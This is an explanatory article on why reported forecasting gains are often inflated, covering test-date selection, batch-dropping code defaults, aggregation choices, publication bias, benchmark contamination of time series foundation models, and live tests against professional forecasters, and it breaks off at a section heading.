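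In 1999 Ryan Sullivan, Timmermann and White applied the reality check to nearly 8,000 rules for trading shares based on past prices. The best rule's advantage over a long historical record survived the correction, but the rule did no better than the benchmark over the following ten years. The reality check corrects for the chance that the best of the rules tested was just lucky, but it can't guarantee that a real pattern will last.

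White's test needs the losses of every model the researcher tried, but most papers report only the models that were kept. A reader who knows only the number of models tried can multiply the p-value by that number, a cruder and stricter correction. A p-value of 0.01 from the best of twenty models becomes 0.2. Including many poor models can also keep White's test from detecting a good one. Hansen's modified test of 2005 reduced this weakness.

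### Test windows that the software drops

Authors can also change the test dates without knowing it. Neural network software processes forecasts in batches of equal size, and a setting called "drop last" discards the final batch if it is incomplete. Many forecasting researchers inherited this setting from Informer's published code.

In the hourly electricity transformer dataset ETTh1, the standard test period covers four months, or about 2,880 hours, which gives 2,785 starting points for 96-hour forecasts. If the software drops the last incomplete batch, it leaves out one starting point with batches of 32 and 225 with batches of 512. Those 225 are 8% of the test, and all come from the last nine days or so. Two authors who tested identical forecasts with these two batch sizes would report different errors. An author who tried several batch sizes and kept the one with the lowest test error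 would also be choosing which dates to test on.

The setting was originally meant to prevent a weighting error. *XCTFormer* (2026), which introduces a forecasting model, explains that older code averaged the error within each batch and then averaged the batches, which would have given forecasts in an incomplete batch too much weight. In the ETTh1 example, each of the last 225 forecasts would have counted more than twice as much as each of the others. Discarding the incomplete batch solved that problem but wasted data. Newer code usually keeps the last batch and weights each batch by its size.

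The problem has been public for years. The developers of the FITS model documented it, as did Qiu and Hu (2024) in *TFB*, a benchmark built to compare forecasting methods under equal conditions. *Scaling Law for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) mentions it and switches the setting off. In September 2026, Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada (2026) checked sixteen official code repositories for *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* Six still discarded test data by default, including one updated in March 2026. Nine kept the last batch, and one had the setting on but lost nothing because it used a batch size of one.

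One of the six belongs to xPatch, whose developers keep the setting so that their results can be compared with the published figures of older models. They say so and link to results without it. Ait Yahia and colleagues advise readers to compare only figures produced after the problem was fixed. The effect is largest on small datasets such as ETTh1, where one batch is a large share of the test data.

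### One marketplace, several conclusions

Once the forecasts and dates are fixed, authors still have to summarize the errors. Islam and Mohammed used the Field Nation data to study how much this step can change the conclusion.

The company's own method ranked second at forecasting the market total but near the bottom at forecasting individual customers. To see where between these two levels its rank fell, they sorted all 5,779 customers by size into groups and forecast each group's total. The table shows the company method's rank among 19 methods by median WAPE and by mean root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), the squared-error counterpart of MASE.

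| Number of groups | Customers per group | Rank by median WAPE | Rank by mean RMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,779 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14 | 14 |
| 25 | 231 | 14 | 14 |
| 125 | 46 | 16 | 17 |
| 625 | 9 | 16 | 17 |

Most of the fall in rank came with the first split, when each group still contained more than a thousand customers. When Islam and Mohammed assigned customers to groups at random, so that each group had some large accounts, the method fell more gradually, from second to sixth, tenth, fifteenth and then sixteenth. An author could therefore present the method as excellent, average or poor by choosing how to group the customers.

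How the evaluator pools the errors also matters. Islam and Mohammed ran the Diebold–Mariano test on 126 errors for the market total and 66,068 for individual customers, and found methods significantly better than the company's only for the customers. A test with 66,068 errors can detect tiny differences, so a significant difference may be too small to matter. The errors are also not independent, because one shock can affect thousands of customers in the same month. Islam and Mohammed therefore averaged the differences across customers within each month and repeated the test on the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods that had beaten the company's were still significantly better, so the result was not caused by the large number of errors.

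Pooling even reversed the comparison with the company's method for two methods. Mean RMSSE gives every customer equal weight after scaling, and on that measure LightGBM, another form of boosted trees, and a simple seasonal trend method both had lower error than the company's method. In the pooled test, both were significantly worse.

The third choice concerns prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the actual value with a stated probability. Islam and Mohammed built intervals for every method from its own past errors, then scored them with a measure that penalizes wide ranges and outcomes that fall outside them. The ranking by intervals had a correlation of only 0.39 with the ranking by single-value forecasts, and 0.02 for customers who buy irregularly. DeepAR, a neural network trained on all the customers together, ranked first for single-value forecasts and eleventh for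 intervals.

DeepAR was also consistently the worst of the thirteen models in Roque and colleagues' tests. The two studies differ in data, error measure and setup, but a reader who saw only one would get the wrong idea of how DeepAR performs in general.

Islam and Mohammed repeated the exercise on public data to check whether the effects were specific to their firm. On monthly sales from ten Walmart stores, a method of the same kind ranked first of seven on total sales and last on individual products. It also went from first to last on Australian tourism data, where even the small series are smooth, but only one of the six other methods was significantly better. The unit of analysis therefore seems to affect rankings generally, and most strongly where individual series are erratic. The reordering by intervals did not recur, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.89 on the Walmart data.

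Field Nation's forecasting system picks several methods for each customer based on past accuracy and averages their forecasts. Islam and Mohammed report that the system closed 55% of the gap between the old method and a perfect choice made with hindsight. They also report that using DeepAR for every customer with enough history would have closed 52%. If they had reported only the first figure, readers would have credited the selection system with a gain that mostly comes from using any strong method.

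### A fixed split and a rolling origin

The choice of test design can also decide whether there is a clear winner. In *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026) compared forecasts of PM10, or small airborne particles, at one monitoring station in Elche, Spain. When XGBoost was fitted on data up to 2022 and tested on 2023, its error was 23–30% lower than the naive forecast's at every horizon from one to seven days. In a rolling-origin test with monthly refitting from 2020 to 2023, its error one day ahead was 19% higher than the naive forecast's. SARIMA, the seasonal version of ARIMA, beat both XGBoost and the naive forecast at all seven horizons in the rolling test.

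The paper's title claims more than this comparison supports. The two tests covered different years, so the change could come from the dates instead of the design. García Crespi and colleagues also tested SARIMA only with rolling origins, so there is no fixed-split ranking of SARIMA and XGBoost to reverse.

Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, ran a better-controlled version at 425 European and 365 American stations. They compared the same three methods under both designs and scored them on the same dates, the start of each month over two years. The best method differed between the two designs on most horizons at 35.3% of the European stations and 31.5% of the American ones.

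To judge whether these rates were high, Monahan and da Silva also varied small details within each design. Moving the end of the fitting data by one or three months changed the winner at 0.8% of the European stations, and moving the refitting day by fifteen days changed it at 4.9%. Switching designs therefore mattered much more than either detail. At the typical station, the fixed split stopped fitting nearly two years before the test. When the fitting data were extended up to the start of the test, the rankings from the two designs still differed almost as much as before, so old data was not the main cause.

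They also calculated a model confidence set for each station and horizon, which keeps every model not found to be significantly worse than the best. In Europe, all three models stayed in the set in 65.3% of cases with rolling origins and monthly refitting, but in only 9.1% with a fixed split. An author who ran both designs and wanted to show a clear difference between the models would pick the fixed split.

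With nine methods instead of three, the winner changed between designs at 60.2% of the European stations. When more methods are compared, the best few are more often close in accuracy, so small differences in setup can change which one wins. Moving the refitting day while keeping the same scored dates changed the winner at 22.8% of stations. In an earlier version of this check, almost none of the scored dates matched, and the winner changed at 85.9% of stations. Each station had only about 24 scored dates per horizon, so the choice of dates could matter more than the choice of design.

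Monahan and da Silva also revisited Elche, using a more complete record from the same station. In the rolling test, XGBoost beat the naive forecast by 13% one day ahead, whereas it lost by 19% in the original study. When they filtered the data more strictly, XGBoost lost to the naive forecast again, but SARIMA did not regain its lead over the other methods. By their measure, Elche was in the 10% of European stations where the design affected the ranking least. Results from hundreds of stations support the broad claim that designs change rankings, but the reversal at Elche that prompted the research did not hold up.

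### Results that never appear

Readers can't see the studies that researchers abandon. Suppose many teams develop models that each truly reduce error by 2%, and each team measures its gain with a standard error of 2 percentage points. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, a gain is significant if it exceeds about 3.3%. About 26% of the teams will measure a gain that large, and their average gain will be 4.5%. If only these teams publish, the average published gain will be more than twice the true one, even though every team tested its model honestly and only once.

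Longer tests reduce the exaggeration. With four times as many independent dates, the standard error falls to 1 point, 64% of teams find a significant gain, and the average published gain is 2.6%. Larger published gains in short tests than in long ones are therefore one sign of publication bias. The solar skill scores for short horizons have this pattern, although authors' choice of dates would produce it too.

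Few researchers have been able to count the missing studies, because that requires a list of every study that was started. Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits had such a list for social science experiments run through one American survey program. They reported in 2014 that studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies with null results, mostly because researchers never wrote up the null results.

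Nobody has a comparable list for forecasting models, and the rate may differ. Negative results appear when they overturn a well-known claim, as when the linear models beat the Transformers. Developers have much less to write about when their new model fails to beat its rivals. Forecasting competitions avoid part of the problem because the organizers score every entry, including the bad ones.

### Habit, convenience and intent

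All of these practices make published forecast errors too low, whether or not researchers intend it, though the remedy depends on intent. Fixing shared code removes a bad default, but it won't stop a researcher from deliberately hiding unfavorable results in some other way.

The evidence suggests that researchers kept the "drop last" setting out of habit. They copied it with the rest of Informer's code, it had a technical purpose, and those who kept it usually applied it to competing models as well. The choice of datasets often has a similar explanation. N-BEATS, an earlier neural network, was tested on competition and tourism data, while its successor, NHITS, was tested only on the long-horizon datasets. NHITS had a different purpose, and those datasets were the usual ones for it.

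Some selection is unintentional. Islam and Mohammed report that in their first analysis they mistakenly divided the errors of their company's selection system by a smaller number than they used for its rivals. This made the system look much worse than doing nothing, and they found the mistake. They would have had less reason to check if the mistake had made the system look excellent, so errors in a model's favor are more likely to reach print.

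Researchers can check for selection by rerunning models from many papers on dates and datasets that the authors had but did not report. If the gains are smaller on average than the reported ones, that reveals selection. It doesn't show intent, because an author who stopped trying new test periods once the model performed best, without thinking of it as selection, would produce the same pattern.

Showing that authors deliberately favored their model requires evidence of what they knew when they made their choices. Habit is an unlikely explanation if they shorten their usual test period or replace a dataset only in papers where the old choice would have hurt their model. Version histories and logs of every run can show whether they had already seen the unfavorable results. If they wrote a plan in advance, readers can compare it with the final paper.

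Miao and colleagues wrote such plans for nine experiments, each with numerical criteria for success. They list their departures from the plans and report the criteria they failed. One plan, for example, called for a simple rival as the main reference, but they kept another reference in the main table and added the simple rival beside it. Some doubt remains because they did not file the plans in an outside registry, they typed the times by hand, and in three cases the time on the plan is up to eight minutes later than the first recorded run. They also used the same eight held-out datasets in all nine experiments, and designed the later experiments after seeing earlier results.

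## Results on data the models had not seen

Researchers can't pick the test dates or datasets that suit their model if they haven't seen the values to be forecast. Organizers of forecasting competitions therefore publish the earlier values of many series, keep the latest ones secret and score every entry on them. Testing a model on dates after its release gives similar protection without secrecy. If newer methods are really better, they should still be more accurate than older ones under these conditions.

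### The M4 and M5 competitions

Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher, has organized the M competitions since the early 1980s. For M4, in 2018, he and his colleagues released 100,000 series, 95% of them yearly, quarterly or monthly, and asked for forecasts of the next 6 to 48 values. They ranked entries by an overall weighted average (OWA) of two error ratios:

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE of Naive 2}} + \frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE of Naive 2}}\right)$$

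Naive 2 is the naive forecast with a seasonal adjustment. The main benchmark, Comb, was a plain average of three versions of exponential smoothing. Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won by combining exponential smoothing with a neural network that learned from many series at once.

M5, in 2020, used daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores. Teams forecast 28 days of sales for each product in each store and for totals by department, store, state and other groupings, 42,840 series in all. The score averaged a scaled squared error over twelve levels of aggregation, from single products to total sales. YeonJun In, a student, won by averaging several LightGBM models. The strongest benchmark applied exponential smoothing to each product and added up the forecasts to get the totals.

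| | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's score | 0.821 | 0.520 |
| Benchmark's score | 0.898 | 0.671 |
| Winner's margin | 9% | 22% |
| Entries that failed to beat the benchmark | 32 of 49 (65%) | 5,092 of 5,507 (92%) |

These margins are good evidence of progress, because the organizers fixed the data, the measure and the benchmarks, and no team could see the values it was forecasting. Smyl's lead over the runner-up was only 2%, so a different test period might have produced a different winner, but several teams would probably still have beaten Comb. The last row is as informative as the margins, because most teams were less accurate than a decades-old method, and in M5 almost two-thirds did worse than the seasonal naive forecast.

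In M4, all six entries that used only machine learning were less accurate than Comb, and five of them were also less accurate than Naive 2. Two years later, machine learning dominated M5, where teams had prices, a calendar and thousands of related series to learn from. The M5 winner's error was 53% below the benchmark's on total sales but only 3% below it on single products in single stores.

Each competition also tested each series from only one forecast origin. In M5, the test period for every series was May 23 to June 19, 2016, which included neither Thanksgiving nor Christmas. The winner's 53% lead on total sales is based on 28 daily values. M4 series ended on many different dates, so an unusual month would affect only some of them.

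### Stock return predictors on later data

Economists can retest old claims as new data accumulate. In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) retested 29 predictors of the equity premium on data up to the end of 2021. The predictors came from 26 papers published after Goyal and Welch's 2008 study. More than a third no longer had a significant relationship with returns even on the data used for fitting. Half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample, so at most nine or ten of the 29 passed both tests.

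The retest was lenient because its samples included the periods in which the papers had originally found their predictors. Any lucky results from those years still counted in a predictor's favor, yet many predictors failed.

An earlier draft of *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, with data to 2020, gives results for each predictor. An index published by Bryan Kelly and Seth Pruitt in 2013 explained 3.8% of the variation in returns on the fitting data, a strong result for stock returns. Out of sample its $R^2$ was −2.2%, worse than the benchmark, and its estimated effect was less than half as large in the second half of the record as in the first. A few predictors also predicted well out of sample. One based on companies' accruals, the part of reported profit not received in cash, had an $R^2$ of 12.8% on the fitting data and 16.7% out of sample,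 though with yearly data and therefore few observations.

The predictors may have failed because the original researchers found chance patterns by trying many variables, because investors traded on the patterns until they disappeared, or because the predictors work only under certain conditions, as may be true of those whose gains came from the oil shock of the early 1970s. The retest can't show which cause is responsible, but in every case an investor who trusted the original papers would have been disappointed.

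### Direct and indirect contamination

Data from after the training period are harder to find for time series foundation models. An ordinary model learns from the past of the series it forecasts, so a researcher who trains it on data up to a given date knows what it has seen. A foundation model has already learned from thousands or millions of other series, some of which may cover the test period.

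Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, distinguish direct contamination, where the test series itself was in the training data, from indirect contamination, where the training data included related series from the same dates. For example, a model trained on German share prices through the crash of early 2020 has learned something about American share prices in those weeks, because the pandemic affected both.

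To see how common direct contamination could be, Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 published models. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only about 24 (6%) had never been in any model's training data. Each model's developers had chosen for themselves which data to train on and which to keep for testing. For example, Lag-Llama's developers trained it on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that the developers of Chronos and TimesFM used as unseen test data. In Tan Jerome and Simon's comparison, which included Lag-Llama, foundation models had less than half the error of the best simple method on this dataset.

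The overlaps are hard to spot because archives can give the same data different names. One collection of electricity records is called "Electricity" in two archives and "ECL" in a third. Developers also rescale data or convert them from hourly to daily values, so a search for identical numbers would miss many copies.

Two experiments show that indirect contamination can lower errors. Meyer and colleagues describe work by Rodrigo and Ortiz, who forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro in 2024 with a model that had never seen metro data. When its training data on buses, roads and trains stopped at the start of the test period, its MAE was 439. When those data continued through the test period, the MAE fell 43% to 248. This is close to a worst case, since nearly all the training series rose and fell with metro passenger numbers.

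Meyer and colleagues then made the related series a small part of the training data. They trained a small neural network on 484 series, including seven stock indices such as Germany's DAX and the Dow Jones but not the S&P 500, and used it to forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. One version was trained on the seven indices only up to December 2019, and the other on the same indices through 2020. Until May 1, the second version's average error was 12% lower, at about 190 index points compared with 217 for the first. It did better in eight of ten runs with different random starting values. For the rest of the year the average errors were nearly equal, at 108.7 for the first version and 108.3 for the second. Part of the early gain may come from training on any crash at all, which would also help in forecasting future crashes, so 12% is probably an upper estimate of the effect of contamination in this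 experiment.

### How often a model must see a series

*How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) measured the effect in released models, whereas the experiments above used models built for the purpose. Its first study used daily rainfall from American gauges. The training files for Chronos, an Amazon model family, include the records of some gauges in a network but not others. Yang and colleagues matched the records value by value and took about 300 stretches of 576 days from each group, all from 2010 to 2014. Chronos received the first 512 days of each stretch and forecast the last 64.

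MASE was unsuitable because about 73% of the days were dry. The model's central forecast was usually zero, and its MASE of 0.6398 was exactly what a forecast of zero every day would have scored. The model was scored on its training loss instead, which is higher when the model gave a lower probability to what happened.

All four sizes of Chronos had slightly higher loss on the rain gauges in the training files than on other gauges, the opposite of what would be expected if having seen a gauge's record helped. The gauges in the training files had rain that was harder to predict, and five models from other developers, whose published data lists don't include those gauges, also did worse on them. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues estimate that any advantage from having seen the records is below 5.2% of the loss, or below 5.7% if they allow for neighboring gauges recording the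 same storms. The study is not very sensitive, though, because an advantage would have had to reach 11.5% for this design to detect it four times out of five.

The second study planted copies of rainfall records in a set of training data and continued training the released models on that data. The table shows how many exposures a model needed before it fitted the planted stretch detectably better than stretches it had not seen. An exposure is one presentation of the whole 576-day stretch.

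| Model | Exposures needed, exact copies |
|---|---|
| TimesFM, two versions | 10 |
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 |
| Chronos, 709 million parameters | 20, or 8 when checked after every pass through the data |
| Lag-Llama | 80 |
| Moirai, small version | no effect at 320 |

The smaller Chronos model's average advantage in the loss was 2.2% at 10 exposures and 17% at 20. Yang and colleagues estimate that Chronos's original training included each day of these rainfall records about once, usually as part of a different stretch, and included a given 576-day stretch in full in one of 551 cases. That explains why the first study found nothing. The planted copies also made up 19% of the training data and came last in training, which should make them easier to memorize than one record among millions.

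So one copy of a test series in a very large training set probably does little for Chronos, but this may not hold for other models. TimesFM also improved on series that it had seen only as near copies (after 40 exposures) or blended with other series (after 20), and its original training passed over the data several times. The GIFT-Eval paper, which introduced a benchmark on which several foundation models lead, reports that Moirai scored worse on most of the test datasets when it was retrained without their fitting data. Moirai memorized nothing in the planting experiment, so the original version's advantage on GIFT-Eval may have come from learning how such datasets behave, not from recalling particular values.

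### Testing on later dates

A model cannot have been trained on values recorded after its release, but the later period may be easier or harder to forecast than the earlier one. In the rainfall data, recent periods were easier to forecast than older ones by about twice the gap between the two groups of gauges. A comparison of old and new dates therefore needs a control for difficulty.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, forecast 120 weekly series of Google search volume with two language models and two time series foundation models. They split the test period at June 2024, when both language models' training data ended, and measured error as mean absolute scaled error (MASE).

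| Model | Type | Before June 2024 | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Language model | 0.514 | 0.594 | +16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Language model | 0.606 | 0.681 | +12% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Foundation model | 0.563 | 0.573 | +2% |
| Moirai-2.0 | Foundation model | 0.691 | 0.696 | +1% |

The published table gives the increase in Gemini's error as 14.8%, but its MASE values imply 15.6%. The foundation models' errors hardly changed, so the later period was not much harder to forecast, and most of the increase in the language models' errors probably came from the lack of training data about the later dates. Gemini's error was 9% below TimesFM's before the cutoff and 4% above it afterward, so a test on only the earlier dates would have favored the wrong model for forecasting the future. Some of the researchers developed TimesFM, so they had an interest in this result, although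 Gemini is also a Google model.

A test set is not new to a model just because its data come from a later date. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, compared thirteen methods on data from January 1, 2026 onward: four classical methods, three models trained on each dataset, and six foundation models. The table gives the MASE of the best method of each type. The last column compares the best foundation model with the best of the other seven methods.

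| Data | Foundation model | Classical | Trained on the dataset | Gain over classical | Gain over best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.689 | 0.928 | 0.870 | 26% | 21% |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.073 | 1.499 | 1.202 | 28% | 11% |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 0.620 | 0.746 | 0.786 | 17% | 17% |
| Weather, hourly | 1.043 | 1.191 | 1.093 | 12% | 5% |
| Air quality, hourly | 0.895 | 1.024 | 0.903 | 13% | 1% |
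| Danish electricity, hourly | 1.155 | 1.045 | 1.227 | −11% | −11% |
| Exchange rates, daily | 2.390 | 2.405 | 2.539 | 1% | 1% |

Foundation models won on five of the seven groups. Theta, a simple method that won the M3 competition, ranked first on electricity, though not significantly ahead of the best foundation models. The test found no difference between any of the thirteen methods on exchange rates, including the seasonal naive forecast. Foundation models beat classical methods by 12–13% on weather and air quality, but most of that gain disappears against N-BEATS, the neural network trained on each dataset.

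Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that neither the strength of the seasonal pattern nor the amount of irregularity in the series matched the size of the gains. The gains were largest on Wikipedia page views, which make up most of the data on which Google trained TimesFM. To check whether the training data could explain this, they ranked the six foundation models against each other on every series, which removes the effect of difficulty because all six forecast the same series. The TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than the Chronos models on the 1,500 Wikipedia series, but only 0.09 places better on the other 754.

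The difference is statistically clear but modest, and it comes from one subject and one forecast origin. TimesFM might be good at Wikipedia data for some other reason. The paper also gives every model a release date before January 2026, but Google introduced TimesFM-3 about a year after TimesFM-2.5, which came out in the fall of 2025. Dropping TimesFM-3 would change little, since the older version has nearly the same errors on all seven groups.

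Whether familiarity counts as bias depends on the reader's own data. Someone forecasting web traffic will benefit from a model trained on years of it and can expect the 26% gain, but someone forecasting sales of spare parts should expect less, even though the training data contained no test values.

### Fresh datasets and live forecasts

Benchmark builders have responded to contamination in different ways. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) kept public data and asked developers to declare any overlap with their training data. It has 100 forecasting tasks from 96 datasets, with up to 20 forecast origins per task. If a developer reports having trained on a dataset, the benchmark replaces the model's result there with that of Chronos-Bolt, an older foundation model. This rule replaced 28% of Moirai-2.0's results and 10% of TimesFM-2.5's.

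In the published results, Amazon's Chronos-2 had the lowest errors, with a MASE 35.5% below the seasonal naive forecast's. The reduction was 30.2% for TimesFM-2.5, 30.0% for TiRex, a small recurrent network, and 16.4% for an average of several statistical methods. Because these figures are based on geometric means of error ratios, they also allow direct comparisons between models. Chronos-2's error was 23% below that of the averaged statistical methods, which is a more useful figure than 35.5%. Part of Chronos-2's lead comes from its ability to use extra information, such as prices and holidays, that most of the other models do not use.

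Amazon employees built both fev-bench and Chronos-2. They report that the ranking stayed the same when they dropped Moirai-2.0 and every task on which any other model had declared an overlap. fev-bench's rules don't count training on an hourly version of a dataset and testing on the daily version as overlap. Meyer and colleagues would count it, because both versions contain the same rises and falls.

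*It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduced TIME, a benchmark of 98 tasks on 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex led again, and newer versions of TimesFM, Moirai and Chronos consistently beat older ones. Because the developers had not tuned their models to these datasets, this is better evidence of progress than a lead on a familiar benchmark. However, newer models may have trained on related series from the test dates, which would contaminate the results indirectly. Once the datasets are public, later models can also train on them directly, which makes them a weaker test. TimesFM-3 now leads both fev-bench and TIME.

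Shchur and colleagues defend static tests because a developer can run one in hours and see where a model fails, whereas a test on future data takes months. Live benchmarks use future data despite the delay. The M6 competition collected forecasts of financial assets before anyone knew the prices, then scored them. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this continuously, with public data on weather, rivers, bicycle hire, cryptocurrencies and other subjects. It collects each forecast before the outcome exists, scores it when the outcome arrives, and counts only outcomes from after the model joined.

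Their first results cover June 2026 and ten datasets with complete records. They ranked twelve models on each dataset and averaged the ranks, so a lower average is better. CRPS, the continuous ranked probability score, evaluates the whole range of likely outcomes that a model predicts, not only its central forecast.

| Model | Average rank, RMSE | Average rank, CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
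| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| TiRex | 4.00 | 7.05 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |
| ARIMA | 7.45 | 8.70 |
| Seasonal naive | 9.00 | 10.00 |

Most foundation models ranked ahead of the classical methods, but Toto, a model from the software company Datadog, had a worse average rank on RMSE than every classical method, and TimesFM-2.5 ranked behind ARIMA on CRPS. Ranks don't measure how much more accurate one model is than another, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy a user would gain.

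In Wen and colleagues' comparison by CRPS, Chronos-2, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 ranked highest on the static benchmarks, but Moirai-2.0 and Toto took their places in the live test. Wen and colleagues attribute the reversal to how well models cope with changing conditions, but a fault in data collection could also explain it. LiveHouse-TS treats a model that returns only a single number as certain of that number, which CRPS penalizes. If the ranges from some models were not collected properly, those models would rank well on RMSE and badly on CRPS, as in the first three rows. Moghadasi and Ghaderi, who also used data from 2026, found TimesFM and Chronos-2 among the best models when they scored ranges of outcomes.

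In the weekly rankings for weeks 27 to 30, the lead on CRPS moved between Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS, a model originally built for tables of data. Moirai-2.0, the clear leader in the first month, did not lead in any of these weeks. If these are calendar weeks, they fall mostly in July, so the order changed almost as soon as the first month ended. Ten datasets and a few weeks are not enough to rank models that are close in accuracy. The results do support the broader finding that several foundation models forecast real future values better than classical methods do, at least on RMSE.

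### Professional forecasters and AI bots on the same questions

Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events, runs a live test of a different kind. Its questions ask, for example, whether something will happen by a given date. A team of ten professional forecasters answers them, and so do AI bots, which are programs that use language models to research a question and produce a forecast. Metaculus compares the two sides with a head-to-head score. For a yes-or-no question, it depends on the probability that each side gave to the outcome that occurred:

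$$\text{score} = 100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}$$

Suppose an unexpected event happens, and the bots had given it a probability of 0.2 and the professionals 0.25. The score is −22. On an easier question, probabilities of 0.72 and 0.9 give the same score. Difficulty that lowers both probabilities in the same proportion doesn't change the score, just as the naive error cancels out when researchers test two models on the same dates.

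In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 on average, a tiny lead for the professionals. The p-value was 0.935, so chance alone would often produce a gap at least this large between equally good sides.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
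| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead over the bots was statistically significant in three of the four seasons up to mid-2025 and has nearly vanished since. Because both groups answered the same questions, the shrinking lead is much better evidence that the bots improved than a drop in the bots' errors alone, which could have meant that the questions had become easier. The change between spring and summer 2026, however, was far too small to be significant.

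Asking both sides the same questions doesn't remove every effect of difficulty. If both assign a probability of at least 97% to nearly every outcome that occurs, neither can lead by much, so a season full of easy questions would shrink the gap even if the bots had not improved. The result also depends on which bots are included. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer 2026. On a leaderboard of individuals, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

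## How to check a reported gain

Few forecasting papers are backed by a competition or a live test, so readers usually have to judge a reported gain from the paper itself. They can do this in eight steps, most of which need only a spreadsheet if the series is public.

1. List the test dates and what happened during them.
2. Calculate the naive forecast's error on those dates.
3. Turn the headline figure into an error ratio.
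4. Split the errors into calm and shock periods.
5. Add a second error measure.
6. Test whether the difference could be chance.
7. Count the choices the authors could have made.
8. Look for a later test on new data.

Suppose a paper from early 2025 introduces a neural network that forecasts a country's average electricity price one month ahead. The paper reports an MAE of €7.2 per megawatt-hour, 40% below the €12.0 in a 2023 paper on the same prices. It also reports that a linear regression had an MAE of €8.0 on the network's test dates, so the network's error was 10% lower.

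### Test dates and error ratios

The earlier authors tested on 2021 and 2022, when a gas shortage made prices swing for most of the two years. The new authors tested on 2023 and 2024, when prices were calm except for four months after a pipeline closed. The reader downloads the monthly prices and calculates the error of a forecast that repeats the previous month's price.

| | Test dates | Model's MAE | Naive MAE | Error ratio |
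|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier paper | 2021–2022 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 0.75 |
| New paper | 2023–2024 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 0.80 |

The naive forecast's error fell by 44% and the model's by only 40%, so the model's fall is not evidence of progress. The 10% gain over the regression is still worth checking, because both models were tested on the same dates.

For some series, the naive forecast is too weak a yardstick. Solar forecasters have used both the naive forecast and the long-run average. *Verification of deterministic solar forecasts* recommends the best weighted combination of the two as a common standard. For a series with a stable average $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, that combination is

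$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \rho\, y_t + (1-\rho)\,\mu$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between values $h$ steps apart. Its mean squared error is $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$, compared with $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$ for the naive forecast and $\sigma^2$ for the average. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the two simple forecasts are equally accurate and the combination's RMSE is 13% lower than theirs. A model that beats both by 13% may therefore have learned nothing more than how to mix them. If $\rho$ is 0.95, the combination improves on the naive forecast by only about 1%, and the naive forecast will do.

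Dazhi Yang, who proposed this combination for day-ahead solar forecasts, explained the need for a shared standard in an AIP Publishing announcement: "all papers claim superiority, which is clearly not possible".

### Calm months, shock months and a second measure

The authors of the invented paper published their monthly forecasts, so the reader can split the errors.

| MAE, € per megawatt-hour | 20 calm months | 4 shock months | All 24 months |
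|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 5.4 | 16.2 | 7.2 |
| Linear regression | 5.6 | 20.0 | 8.0 |
| Naive forecast | 5.2 | 28.0 | 9.0 |

In calm months, the naive forecast was slightly better than both models. The four shock months, all part of one event, account for 79% of the network's lead over the regression and all of its lead over the naive forecast.

The reader should define the shock by something other than the forecast errors or the prices, such as the date the pipeline closed. Scoring only the months with extreme prices would favor a model that always forecasts extreme prices.

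The network's RMSE is 10.1 and the regression's is 11.0, a gain of 8%, so the second measure agrees with the first. Adding a measure that matches how people will use the forecast would be more informative, because MAE and RMSE can agree and still miss an important fault. *Projection of global daily CO2 emissions in 2026* (2026) contains a real example. It compares forecasts from Prophet, a widely used forecasting program, with a seasonal naive forecast of daily emissions for the last 92 days of each year from 2021 to 2025.

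| Average over five years | Prophet | Seasonal naive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily MAE, million tonnes | 2.63 | 3.69 | 0.71 |
| Daily RMSE, million tonnes | 3.30 | 4.58 | 0.72 |
| Error in the annual total, million tonnes | 154 | 66.7 | 2.31 |

Prophet was closer on a typical day, but more of its errors went in the same direction, so they added up over the quarter. The seasonal naive forecast's daily errors were typically larger but canceled out more, so it was the better choice for someone who wanted the annual total.

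### Testing the difference

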